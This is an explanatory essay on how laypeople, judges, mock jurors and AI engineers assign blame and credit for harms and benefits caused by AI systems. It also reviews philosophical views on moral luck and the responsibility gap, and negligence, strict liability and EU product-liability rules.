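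Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their ratings. Those who said the AI was at fault blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. Some people may see the machine and its maker as almost the same target, or treat the developer like a supervisor who answers for a subordinate. Participants in all three experiments also thought developers and deployers had a greater duty than the AI to make sure its decisions were correct. Even at Stanford, the hospital's leaders apologized after the doctors protested.

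Research on shared driving suggests that the scapegoat may be the human user rather than the machine. In 2016, a driver died when neither he nor his Tesla's Autopilot system braked for a lorry, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after both the car and its backup driver reacted too late. According to Awad and colleagues, the press focused mainly on the humans. A rumour spread that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. If people want someone other than the developer to blame, they may find it more satisfying to blame a distracted person than software.

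People can blame an AI and still seek to hold the company behind it accountable. Adam Raine, an American teenager, took his own life in 2025 after becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and telling it about his suicidal thoughts. Carro and Lagnado note that his family blamed the chatbot and took its maker, OpenAI, to court. The family's lawyer alleged that OpenAI knew the product was broken, which is a claim of foresight and not just carelessness. It is for the court to decide whether that is true. One family's lawsuit doesn't show what the wider public thought, and the family had a practical reason to sue the company, since nobody can collect damages from a chatbot.

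The experiments may make developers look easier to hold to account than they are. In the bank story, an investigation has already established that the developer ignored its test results or skipped the tests. Participants who read the story without a developer could rate only Henry and the AI. After a real accident, the public is often in the same position, at least until internal documents come out or former employees speak. Secrecy could then protect a developer even if no one scapegoats the machine, because people don't know what the developer did wrong.

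## How judges, jurors and AI professionals judge

In most of the experiments so far, members of the public judged the harm. But if a patient sues over an AI system, judges or jurors decide who is at fault. Long before that, engineers decide which harms to test for. Legal training might help people judge what someone intended without being swayed by the result. Engineers might have a more realistic idea of what a developer could have foreseen, but they also have a reason to judge developers leniently.

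### Judges and the chairman

Criminal law usually treats aiming at a harm as worse than knowing that it will happen. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, calls the first state of mind "purpose" and the second "knowledge". A judge who applied this distinction to Knobe's stories would say that the chairman acted knowingly but not intentionally in both.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), gave both stories to 36 professional judges in France, where juries of laypeople are rare. ("Mens rea", Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires.) The judges had almost 17 years of experience on average, and two-thirds listed criminal law as a speciality. Of the judges, 86% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said he had helped it intentionally.

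The gap of 75 percentage points is larger than in Knobe's original experiment and smaller than in the German survey. It is more striking because each judge read both stories and could compare them. Kneer and Skoczeń found that seeing both endings greatly weakened outcome bias, but 28 of these 36 judges still gave different answers about the harm and the help.

The judges' views on blame were just as lopsided. While 83% of them blamed the harmful chairman, 74% said the helpful one deserved neither praise nor blame. The paper's labels for the remaining answers are unclear, but at most 26% of the judges praised the helpful chairman.

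Only about a third of the judges the researchers contacted took part, and they may not be typical. In a separate survey of 59 French lawyers, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found a smaller gap: 59% called the harm intentional and 21% called the help intentional. The lawyers were 27 percentage points less likely than the judges to call the harm intentional. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but the two surveys may have differed in more than the participants' profession.

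### Are the judges making a mistake?

The judges may have been applying the law rather than misjudging the chairman. In *Not as Bad as Painted?*, Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020) point out that German law and systems influenced by it treat some harms as intentional even when the person foresaw but didn't want them. Courts have no matching standard for help, because they don't try people for improving the environment. A judge could therefore use the legal meaning of "intentionally" for the harm and the everyday meaning for the help. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde didn't ask their judges to answer as if they were in court, so we can't tell which meaning they used.

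Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde mainly worry that judges who call a foreseen harm intentional may treat a defendant who merely accepted causing it like one who was trying to cause it. The same confusion could matter when an AI company's customers seek compensation. In *Intention, cause, et responsabilité*, Bourgeois-Gironde and Kneer note that French civil law also distinguishes intentional from unintentional faults, and that intention can affect how much of the compensation each wrongdoer pays. If a developer's engineers saw longer waits in a trial run, a judge might call the harm intentional and make the developer pay more than the hospital, even though the developer never wanted anyone to wait.

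Even if the law counts foreseen harm as intentional, a large harm shouldn't be more intentional than a small one. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested this on another 32 French judges. In their scenario, a mayor approves a new road after hearing that it will affect animals in the construction zone, and says he doesn't care about the environment. Some judges read that the animals were temporarily disturbed, and others that they died. The judges rated how much they agreed that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.33 in the mild version and 5.18 in the severe one. Average blame rose from 3.53 to 5.59.

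But a judge might reasonably think that briefly disturbing some animals doesn't harm the environment, so the mayor can't have harmed it intentionally. Prochownik and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 law students, all in at least their third semester, and 80 laypeople. The severe version raised the average intention rating by 0.75 points among the students and by 1.52 among the laypeople. Five students who disagreed that the mayor had acted intentionally said their reason was that there had been no harm. When the researchers left them out, the difference among the students shrank to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant.

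Leaving them out was bound to shrink the difference, because all five had read the mild version and given low ratings. A second experiment, with 194 law students and 200 laypeople, is more convincing. It used four new stories in which even the milder outcome was clearly harmful. In one, a chief physician tests a drug that makes patients lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither group reliably rated the worse outcomes as more intentional.

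But participants had seen little difference between the two levels of harm. The law students rated the milder harms 5.44 out of 7 and the worse ones 5.75. In *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), Prochownik, Feiertag and colleagues widened that difference and still found no effect of severity on judgments of intention, among legal experts or laypeople. The judges' answers about the mayor are therefore weak evidence that they would call an AI company's conduct more intentional because more people suffered. These later experiments didn't test the large gap between harm and help, which is a separate finding.

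A company's reputation may matter more than the size of the harm. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments with 1,446 participants about company directors who cause a harmful side effect. Both laypeople and legal professionals thought that morally bad directors had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones, and gave them more blame and punishment. The severity of the harm had only weak and inconsistent effects.

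### What legal training does change

Lawyers judge some things differently from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes research on rules such as "no vehicles in the park". Read literally, that rule would keep out an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor. Most people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose but give more weight to the wording, and lawyers favor the wording even more strongly.

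Training seems to give less protection against outcome bias. Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023), in *Biases in legal decision-making*, found that outcome bias affected laypeople, law students, prosecutors and defence lawyers similarly. A developer that took a sensible risk and was unlucky can't assume that a lawyer will judge it more fairly than a member of the public would.

Even when lawyers and the public differ, the lawyers' legal education may not be the reason. Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath (2021), in *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, tested this with stories about attempted murder. In one story, a runner sprinkles hazelnuts on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them. In one version the rival survives, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain peanuts, which he is allergic to. The runner's attempt is the same in both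 versions and should carry the same penalty, but earlier research had found that people punish it less when something else causes the death.

The researchers expected only advanced law students to resist this error, but beginning law students, advanced philosophy students and advanced science students resisted it too, with 252 people in each group. People who had never been to university showed the error, though in only one of the two stories. If the researchers had compared advanced law students only with that group, they might have credited legal training with something that university students in general share. Most comparisons of judges with the public have the same weakness.

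### Mock jurors and generative AI

In the United States, jurors without legal training often decide how much each party is at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to play this role in cases involving generative AI, which produces text, sound or other material on request. Each person judged two of four cases:

- A fraudster clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping, and her husband pays without checking.
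- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system, and ignores the system's advice to see a doctor.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals it.
- An AI system deletes business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Nobody intended the AI's part in these harms, and the mock jurors learned that a party is legally at fault only if it was careless, contributed to the harm and could have foreseen it. The study therefore mostly concerns harm that was foreseeable but not foreseen. None of its cases involves a helpful side effect. The company in each case is the deployer, and the researchers assume that any separate developer would settle its share with the deployer by contract.

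The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors assigned it fault in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but in 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. The researchers wrote the first two cases so that the deployer contributed to the harm and the other two so that it didn't. Jurors may be more likely to blame an AI when its deployer is also at fault.

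The jurors' answers also provided a new test of the path model of blame, which predicted which party got more fault better than it predicted the size of each share. Each juror had said whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Once the AI was no longer among the parties sharing fault, the party with more of these features got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the jurors' percentages were shuffled at random. But two parties with identical features got shares within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

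### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript changed them in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
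| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire 15% to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the deployer's share from 40% to 47% (40/85). Juror C gave the victim and the user more than either method would, and reduced the deployer's share.

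Whether fault has shifted unfairly to the victim or user depends on who ought to take the machine's share. If the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, both B and C let it off too lightly. By that standard, some of the AI's fault moved to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. American courts usually follow a different method when a wrongdoer can't pay, dividing the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. By that standard, B did nothing unusual and only answers like C's count. There were 26 of these among 95, or 27%. (The researchers had to leave out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing left to scale up.)

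The range from 27% to 73% therefore reflects a disagreement about fairness rather than a margin of error. Even 27% may overstate the announcement's effect. People often change their answers when they repeat a question, and Nguyen and colleagues had no control group that divided the fault again without hearing that the AI couldn't be at fault.

### When fault turns into money

In the last phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect payment, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed. Some rules reduce payment in proportion to the victim's fault, so a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss receives $99,000. Under the harshest rule, that victim receives nothing. Two milder rules deny payment only when the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Under another rule, which favours the victim, a company with even 1% of the fault may have to pay all the compensation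 the victim is owed, including the share of a user who has no money.

Jurors could help the victim by changing the percentages slightly, but few did. Among jurors who learned a rule with a cliff, 10 of 258 answers moved across it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among those who learned only gradual rules, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same lines. Across the four cliff rules combined, the share of answers on the victim's side of the line rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four had a reliable effect by itself.

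People who moved a share of fault across a threshold that affects who pays didn't mention money when they explained why. One juror raised the deployer's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, the point at which it might have to pay everyone's share of the damages. This juror now assumed that the deployer had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story didn't say. Another juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let him keep his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

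Real jurors might adjust the fault percentages to change the compensation more often than mock jurors did, since they meet the victim and their verdict has consequences. Many of the mock jurors also had little opportunity to make such adjustments. Under the rule that denies all compensation to a victim with any fault, only 23% of answers started in the range that the researchers considered close enough to the cutoff for a good test.

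### Are juries biased against companies?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Valerie Hans found no support in her research on jurors for a simple version of the deep-pockets theory, the common fear among companies that jurors will make them pay because they can afford it. Her jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. The mock jurors were similarly hard on the man who followed the weight-loss plan, giving him 64% of the fault on average.

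A higher standard could still work against an AI developer. Jurors may expect a company with hundreds of engineers to find a problem they would forgive a lone programmer for missing, so more of the harms it didn't foresee will seem foreseeable to them.

A company that did look for the problem may not fare better. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi presented cases in which a company's product had caused deaths to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Some of the companies had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and decided against it. Participants set higher punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer on top of compensating the victim, for companies that had done this analysis. They also penalised companies more for placing a higher value on a life, although such a company would pay for more safety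 improvements. The higher value may have given them a larger number to start from.

The companies had foreseen these harms and had put a dollar value on death in writing. Viscusi's results suggest that a document recording why a company accepted a risk can hurt it in court even if the reasoning was sound. They don't mean that jurors would punish a developer for testing its product and fixing the problems it found.

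### Which harms AI professionals accept as theirs

AI professionals may answer differently because the product could be their own. *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), by Will Orr and Jenny Davis, draws on interviews with 21 people who worked on AI in Australia. The interviewees accepted some responsibility for the ethics of their products, but thought it was limited because more powerful organisations set the terms of their work, users decided what to do with the product, and the systems kept developing beyond their control.

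David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) and found a narrower sense of responsibility. Under guidelines for responsible AI, engineers should consider how their systems might do harm, but many of those interviewed didn't think they had the power, ability or duty to do so. AI products combine pieces of software from different makers, so someone who writes one piece may never learn what the finished product does.

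The public may not accept these limits. In Carro and Lagnado's story about the bank, people blamed the developer who had skipped safety tests more than anyone else. But they were judging a stranger after a disaster, while the engineers were discussing their own work in general. Giving engineers the same story would help show whether they are more lenient. The technology workers in the hiring study by Bigman and colleagues did judge someone else's algorithm, and they were still outraged when it discriminated.

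Neither set of interviews compared responsibility for harm with credit for unplanned benefits. To be consistent, an engineer who says a harmful side effect was beyond her control should say the same of a helpful one, but researchers would have to ask about both to find out whether she does.

| Group | Did they judge harm and help? | Kind of side effect |
|---|---|---|
| French judges, on the chairman | Both | Foreseen |
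| French lawyers, on the chairman | Both | Foreseen |
| Managers in the German survey | Both | Foreseen |
| French judges and German law students, on severity | Harm only | Foreseen |
| Mock jurors, on generative AI | Harm only | Mostly unforeseen but foreseeable |
| Technology workers in Norway | Harm only | Not specified |
| AI professionals in interviews | Harm and ethics, not credit | Not specified |

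The judges, lawyers and managers who assessed both harmful and beneficial outcomes all read about a chairman rather than an AI developer. None of the groups in the table compared blame for an accidental harm with credit for an accidental benefit.

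## Whether developers deserve more blame than credit

Experiments can show that people blame more readily than they praise, but not whether they should. If Alicke is right that people distort the facts to justify blame they already want to assign, their ratings are poor evidence of what a developer deserves, though the developer may still deserve the blame. Even a judgment that nearly everyone shares could be unfair.

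Researchers struggle to compare an amount of blame with an amount of praise. The moral question is easier in one respect, because philosophers can ask whether it takes less to deserve blame than to deserve credit. Most of their arguments about AI concern harm that nobody foresaw. Few discuss helpful side effects, so readers often have to infer what the arguments imply about credit.

### Careless harm and effortless help

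In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that blame and credit have different requirements. People can be responsible for a bad result they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, they must have made some effort, shown some talent or sacrificed something to bring it about.

The argument is about people who use language models such as ChatGPT. Someone who publishes generated text without checking it is to blame if it misleads readers, even if they put little work into it. A student who hands in a generated exam paper deserves no credit, however good the paper is. One of the co-authors wrote on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions in 2023 that generative AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standards for blame unchanged. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users as "losing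 on both sides" because they take full responsibility but share the credit. Earp and colleagues found some support for this pattern in their four-country experiment.

The student gets no credit because the machine did the work, but developers built the machine, often with great effort and skill, so they might deserve some of the credit that users lose. In the hospital case, the company has certainly earned credit for the savings.

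The company has a weaker claim to credit for the village patients' shorter waits, because its engineers were trying to fill empty slots, not to shorten waits. Similarly, a farmer who builds a good wall to keep sheep in deserves credit for the wall, but not for sheltering the neighbour's roses. Even if the engineers saw the shorter waits in a trial run, the company gave up nothing to keep them. It would have a better claim if it had chosen a less profitable version of the model for the villagers' sake.

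Developers can earn credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, but only sacrifice clearly earns moral praise, the counterpart to moral blame. Effort and talent earn praise for achievement, so a developer can deserve a great deal of credit for skill and no moral praise. Part of the asymmetry between blame and credit therefore comes from comparing moral blame with credit for skill.

The argument applies to developers more easily when it concerns harm. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that organisations developing language models should warn users about inaccurate outputs and improve their content moderation. A developer that neglected these precautions would be careless, which is enough for blame.

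### Luck in both directions

The hospital company that skips a routine check is equally careless whether the village patients' waits grow or shrink. The two cases differ only by luck, so blaming the company only when the waits grow looks arbitrary.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced and Thomas Nagel helped popularize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces it to the Control Principle, the principle that people can be morally judged only for what depends on factors under their control. If the principle is right, two people who differ only in luck deserve the same judgment. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Most people would blame that driver more, although both were equally careless.

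The company that skipped the check is like these drivers. Under the Control Principle, it deserves the same blame in both versions, even the one in which patients benefited. The company that made every reasonable check is more like a driver who obeys every traffic law and hits a dog that runs in front of the car. Nobody could have known that the records supplier would recode the village addresses, so the company deserves no blame if waits got longer and no credit if they got shorter.

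The philosopher Michael Zimmerman softens this conclusion by separating how blameworthy people are from what they are to blame for. A murderer and a would-be murderer whose target survives by tripping at the right moment can be equally blameworthy, although only the first is responsible for a death. Similarly, the careless company would be equally blameworthy in both versions, but it would be to blame for the patients' lost time in one and only for the omission in the other.

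The Control Principle is also hard to limit to some kinds of luck. Nagel pointed out that luck affects people's circumstances and characters as well as the results of their actions. Whether an engineer thinks of comparing village patients with town patients may depend on who trained her. If every kind of luck removes responsibility, people can't be blamed even for harm they foresaw. A developer who appeals to bad luck therefore needs to explain why only that kind of luck is an excuse.

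A common reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. For example, a driver may refuse to give a stranger a lift but must take care not to hit him. Similarly, the hospital company wrongs patients if it carelessly lengthens their waits but has no general duty to shorten them.

This reply justifies blame for careless harm without praise for careless help. It doesn't explain why the same omission should be worse when the company is unlucky, and it can't justify blaming a company that took every reasonable precaution. It also assumes that harm and help are easy to separate, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that many outputs are good for some people and bad for others. For example, a scheduling model that keeps village patients out of double-booked slots probably puts other patients in them.

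### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. According to *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), he saw two obstacles to blaming developers. The first is that they lack control, because many machine-learning methods leave much of the programming to the computer. The second is that they lack knowledge, because they often can't tell how a system arrives at its answers and so can't predict what it will do in a new situation.

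Goetze adds that the gap also affects credit, because responsibility for harm and responsibility for good "stand or fall together". This can still be consistent with the argument that credit is harder to earn, if responsibility is only the first requirement for both blame and credit. A developer who lacked control or knowledge would deserve neither, but one who had both could deserve blame for carelessness and still need to do something more to deserve credit.

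The gap doesn't protect a company that should have known about the harm, but philosophers disagree about when ignorance is a person's own fault. According to Zimmerman, people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. The hospital company would then be to blame if a manager cancelled the comparison of waiting times knowing she shouldn't, but not if nobody thought of making the comparison. George Sher thinks people can be blameworthy without realising they are doing wrong, provided their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. On his view, engineers who habitually forget about patients outside the town could be to blame.

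### The digital zygote

Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, doubt that anyone can apply a "should have known" test to neural networks, the learning systems behind most modern AI. Their title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Diana, who knows everything about the universe, creates a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man who causes a particular event thirty years later. Diana seems blameworthy because she planned the event and knew it would happen.

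Søgaard and Stamatiou replace Diana with an ordinary programmer and the zygote with a network of about 80 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The programmer wants her network to cause the event but can't calculate what it will do, so it becomes an open question whether she is responsible. Most real developers are even less connected to the harm, since they don't want it.

The usual argument for blaming developers is what Søgaard and Stamatiou call the Negligence Argument. Developers control a network's design and training and have the expertise to make it safer, so they are responsible if they fail to prevent a foreseeable harm. But it is hard to tell which harms are foreseeable. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order. It ends at one of possibly billions of solutions, which may not be the best, and the data the network is later used on may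 change. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so developers must be responsible for all of them or for none.

An American court faced a similar choice in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over scales far down the platform, injuring a woman. Most of the judges thought the railway shouldn't have to pay for an injury nobody could have foreseen, but the minority thought a careless person should answer for every consequence. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that human actions are as unpredictable as neural networks, because genes and experiences are also partly random. They therefore see an old problem with responsibility in general rather than a new responsibility gap.

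Their dilemma depends on a demanding definition of foresight, in which an event is foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability. By that standard, a one-in-three chance of longer waits wouldn't be foreseeable, although a company that knew the risk and went ahead could hardly claim to be surprised.

Developers also don't need to predict each output to find a harmful pattern. An insurer can estimate how many customers will crash their cars without knowing which ones will. Similarly, the hospital company can run its finished model on past records and compare average waits. Random starting numbers don't prevent this comparison. The distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm therefore still applies to side effects that appear in averages, though it is harder to draw for rare events and for conditions that change after release.

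Søgaard and Stamatiou also consider replacing blame with risk management. Regulators would ask whom they must restrain to prevent further harm, and could test products before release or take dangerous ones off the market. This may be good policy, but it doesn't establish what developers deserve.

### Delegating to a machine

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that developers are responsible for harm even though they may have neither control nor knowledge when it occurs. The thesis focuses on harms that people reasonably failed to foresee.

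In some of Porter's cases, the system behaves as expected but has an unexpected effect. In one, a study assistant gives a seventeen-year-old detailed information about Nazi medical experiments, and the student has flashbacks for weeks. In other cases, the system behaves unexpectedly. For example, an unusual instruction and the noise of a lawnmower cause a lifting robot to wrench an elderly man's shoulders. Porter counts harms within a system's known error rate as foreseen, even if nobody wants them. These would include some of the mistakes that worry Søgaard and Stamatiou, such as a spam filter blocking a vital medical email.

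Porter compares using an autonomous system to delegating a task. People who authorise someone to act in their place must answer for the consequences as if they had acted themselves, and delegating means giving up direct control. Developers, regulators and users each contribute to the decision to delegate, so each must be ready to justify their part in it.

Someone can be answerable for a harm without deserving blame for it. According to Porter, people escape blame only if they weren't negligent, considered moral questions such as who bears the risk, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. A careful company could therefore be to blame for longer waits it couldn't have foreseen if it released the model merely to increase its profits. It might escape blame if the savings paid for more treatment.

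This standard seems too harsh for ordinary life. Few people would blame a careful driver who hits a child on the way to buy a newspaper, even though the trip had no great moral purpose. Porter defends the strictness by arguing that delegating to machines exposes people to surprising harms that nobody directly controls. This argument is more convincing for a robot that lifts frail people than for scheduling software that usually fails by making people wait longer.

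Porter doesn't offer a matching account of unplanned benefits. If the results of delegation belong to the people who delegate, they should deserve some credit for the good ones too. But a company that only wanted to save money would lack the motive that moral praise seems to require.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) gives a simpler reason why careful developers may still be answerable for harm. On this account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener borrows an example from Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He doesn't deserve blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, an assurance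 that he took care and perhaps an apology.

Kiener bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Someone who doesn't take their children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a duty to guard against accidents still gives the driver something to do after his precautions fail. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Even so, the parents can't know whether he was careful until someone explains what happened, which is a good reason to expect him to cooperate.

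Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility in AI rather than a gap. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, its software engineers, testers and user may all have helped to cause the accident and had a duty to guard against it. The hospital company would likewise owe the village patients an explanation of how the recoded addresses lengthened their waits. It would owe them no such explanation if their waits had shrunk, because nobody has a duty to guard against a benefit. Developers can therefore owe people more after a harmful accident than people owe them after a helpful one, even if the developers deserve no blame or credit for either.

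### Accepting praise while deflecting blame

Goetze worries that computing professionals may exploit uncertainty about who is responsible, accepting praise for their systems while resisting demands to repair the damage those systems cause. *Excuses, excuses* makes the related complaint that the industry treats AI developers as marginal moral agents, although they are central to the business, and lets them avoid thinking about their responsibilities.

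Goetze bases the remedy on parents' responsibility for their children. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin, the parents should apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it. They have shaped the child's behaviour so much that it is unclear where their own part in it ends. Developers shape a system by choosing its data, setting its goals and deciding when it is ready, so they should make amends for the harm it causes even if they aren't to blame. They may also take some credit for the good it does, as proud parents do. On this view, a company that celebrates when its system unexpectedly shortens waiting times should be just as ready to apologise if the system unexpectedly lengthens them.

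A company can sometimes accept praise and reject blame without being inconsistent. It can fairly take credit for savings it worked to achieve and deny blame for harm it couldn't have foreseen. Its position is harder to defend if it tells customers that it understands its model thoroughly and then tells injured patients that nobody could have understood it.

Søgaard and Stamatiou consider a financial version of this complaint, which they call the Flipside Argument. It holds that developers profit when their networks do well, so they should also be responsible when the networks do harm. As with a gamble, it seems fair that someone who keeps the winnings should cover the losses. But a gambler who loses isn't a worse person than one who makes the same bet and wins, so the argument supports compensating victims better than it supports blaming developers.

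### Verdicts on the six cases

The table applies these views to the hospital company. Several entries are inferences, because most of the philosophers wrote only about harm.

| View | Foreseen | Unforeseen but foreseeable | Unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | Harm: blame. Help: no credit without effort, talent or sacrifice. | Harm: blame. Help: no credit. | Harm: no blame. Help: no credit. |
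| Control Principle | Judge only the decision to release the model. | Equal blame for skipping the check in both versions. | No blame or credit. |
| Matthias's responsibility gap | No gap, so ordinary standards apply. | No gap if the company should have known. | Nobody deserves blame or credit. |
| Søgaard and Stamatiou | The dilemma doesn't arise, because the company knew. | Responsible for all harms or for none. | Responsible for all harms or for none. |
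| Porter | Harm: must answer, with blame unless care and purpose justify the risk. Help: credit only for a good purpose. | Harm: must answer, with blame for negligence. Help: credit only for a good purpose. | Harm: must answer, with blame unless the purpose justified the risk. Help: credit only for a good purpose. |
| Kiener | Harm: must answer, with blame if it failed to take due care. Help: nothing to answer for. | Harm: must answer, with blame for lack of care. Help: nothing to answer for. | Harm: must answer, without blame. Help: nothing to answer for. |
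| Goetze | Harm: blame and a duty to make amends. Help: some credit. | Harm: blame and a duty to make amends. Help: some credit. | Harm: a duty to make amends, without blame. Help: some credit. |

The views differ least about foreseen harm. The company knew that village patients would wait longer and chose the savings, so it deserves blame unless the savings were important enough to justify the waits. It deserves little moral praise for foreseen help, because it would have released the model anyway. It is therefore reasonable to blame the company more for the harm than to praise it for the help, whether or not people are right to call only the harm intentional.

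The main disagreement about unforeseeable harm is whether to blame a careful company that had a poor purpose. Porter would, while others would ask the company only to explain itself or make amends. The second position seems fairer because patients still get a response, but a company that checked for harm isn't treated like one that didn't.

The careless company whose patients benefited is the easiest to misjudge. It deserves some blame for skipping the check and no moral praise for the shorter waits. But people rarely investigate good outcomes, so they may not discover that the company skipped the check until a later version of the model harms someone.

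## Liability rules for unforeseen harm

When an AI system injures someone, a court has to decide who pays, even if philosophers disagree about who deserves blame. Under some liability rules, that depends on what the developer should have foreseen, which hindsight bias makes hard to judge fairly, while under others foresight matters less or not at all. None of these rules entitles a developer to payment for helpful side effects.

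### Negligence, strict liability and the development-risk defence

Suppose the village patient whose illness worsens during a longer wait sues the software company for negligence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, she would generally have to prove in an American court that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that her injury would not have happened without the breach, that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected, and that she suffered a loss the court can compensate.

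One well-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). As FindLaw explains it, a company isn't negligent if the benefit of not taking care was larger than the expected harm. Skipping a precaution is therefore negligent only if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

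Suppose an extra test would cost a company $2,000 and would prevent a $500,000 injury that otherwise has a 0.2% chance of happening. The expected harm is $1,000, so the company can reasonably skip the test. But jurors who know about the injury may overestimate how likely it was. If they put the chance at 1%, the expected harm becomes $5,000 and the company seems careless, so it would owe $500,000 even though skipping the test was reasonable.

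The same test applies if the company foresaw the harm. Accepting a known risk isn't always careless, because the savings may justify it, although Viscusi's participants punished companies for weighing such savings against the risk. The side-effect effect could also lead a jury to think the company harmed the patient intentionally, which may make the jury more willing to add punitive damages.

Strict liability removes the question of whether the developer was careful. In product claims, though, the injured person usually still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A wish to blame could distort both judgments. If Alicke is right, people exaggerate a company's role in causing harm when they dislike the company.

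The development-risk defence is an exception to strict liability: a company is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Hindsight bias can return here, because a defect that every engineer now understands may seem to have been easy to discover.

| Rule | Foreseen harm | Unforeseen but foreseeable harm | Unforeseeable harm | Where judgments can be lopsided |
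|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays if going ahead was unreasonable | Pays if it failed to take reasonable care | Doesn't pay | How likely the harm seemed, and how much care was reasonable |
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays | Pays | Whether the product was defective, what caused the harm, and how large the damages should be |
| Strict liability with the development-risk defence | Pays | Pays | Pays unless nobody could have discovered the defect | The same judgments as under strict liability, and whether the defect was discoverable |

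The defence is narrower than the excuse of having taken reasonable care. Suppose only a $10 million test would have revealed a rare defect. A careful company may reasonably skip that test and owe nothing under negligence law. But someone could have discovered the defect, so the defence fails and the company has to pay.

### The European Union's new directive

This difference will soon affect AI developers in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay when defective products injure people, even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless, and it counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products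 stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

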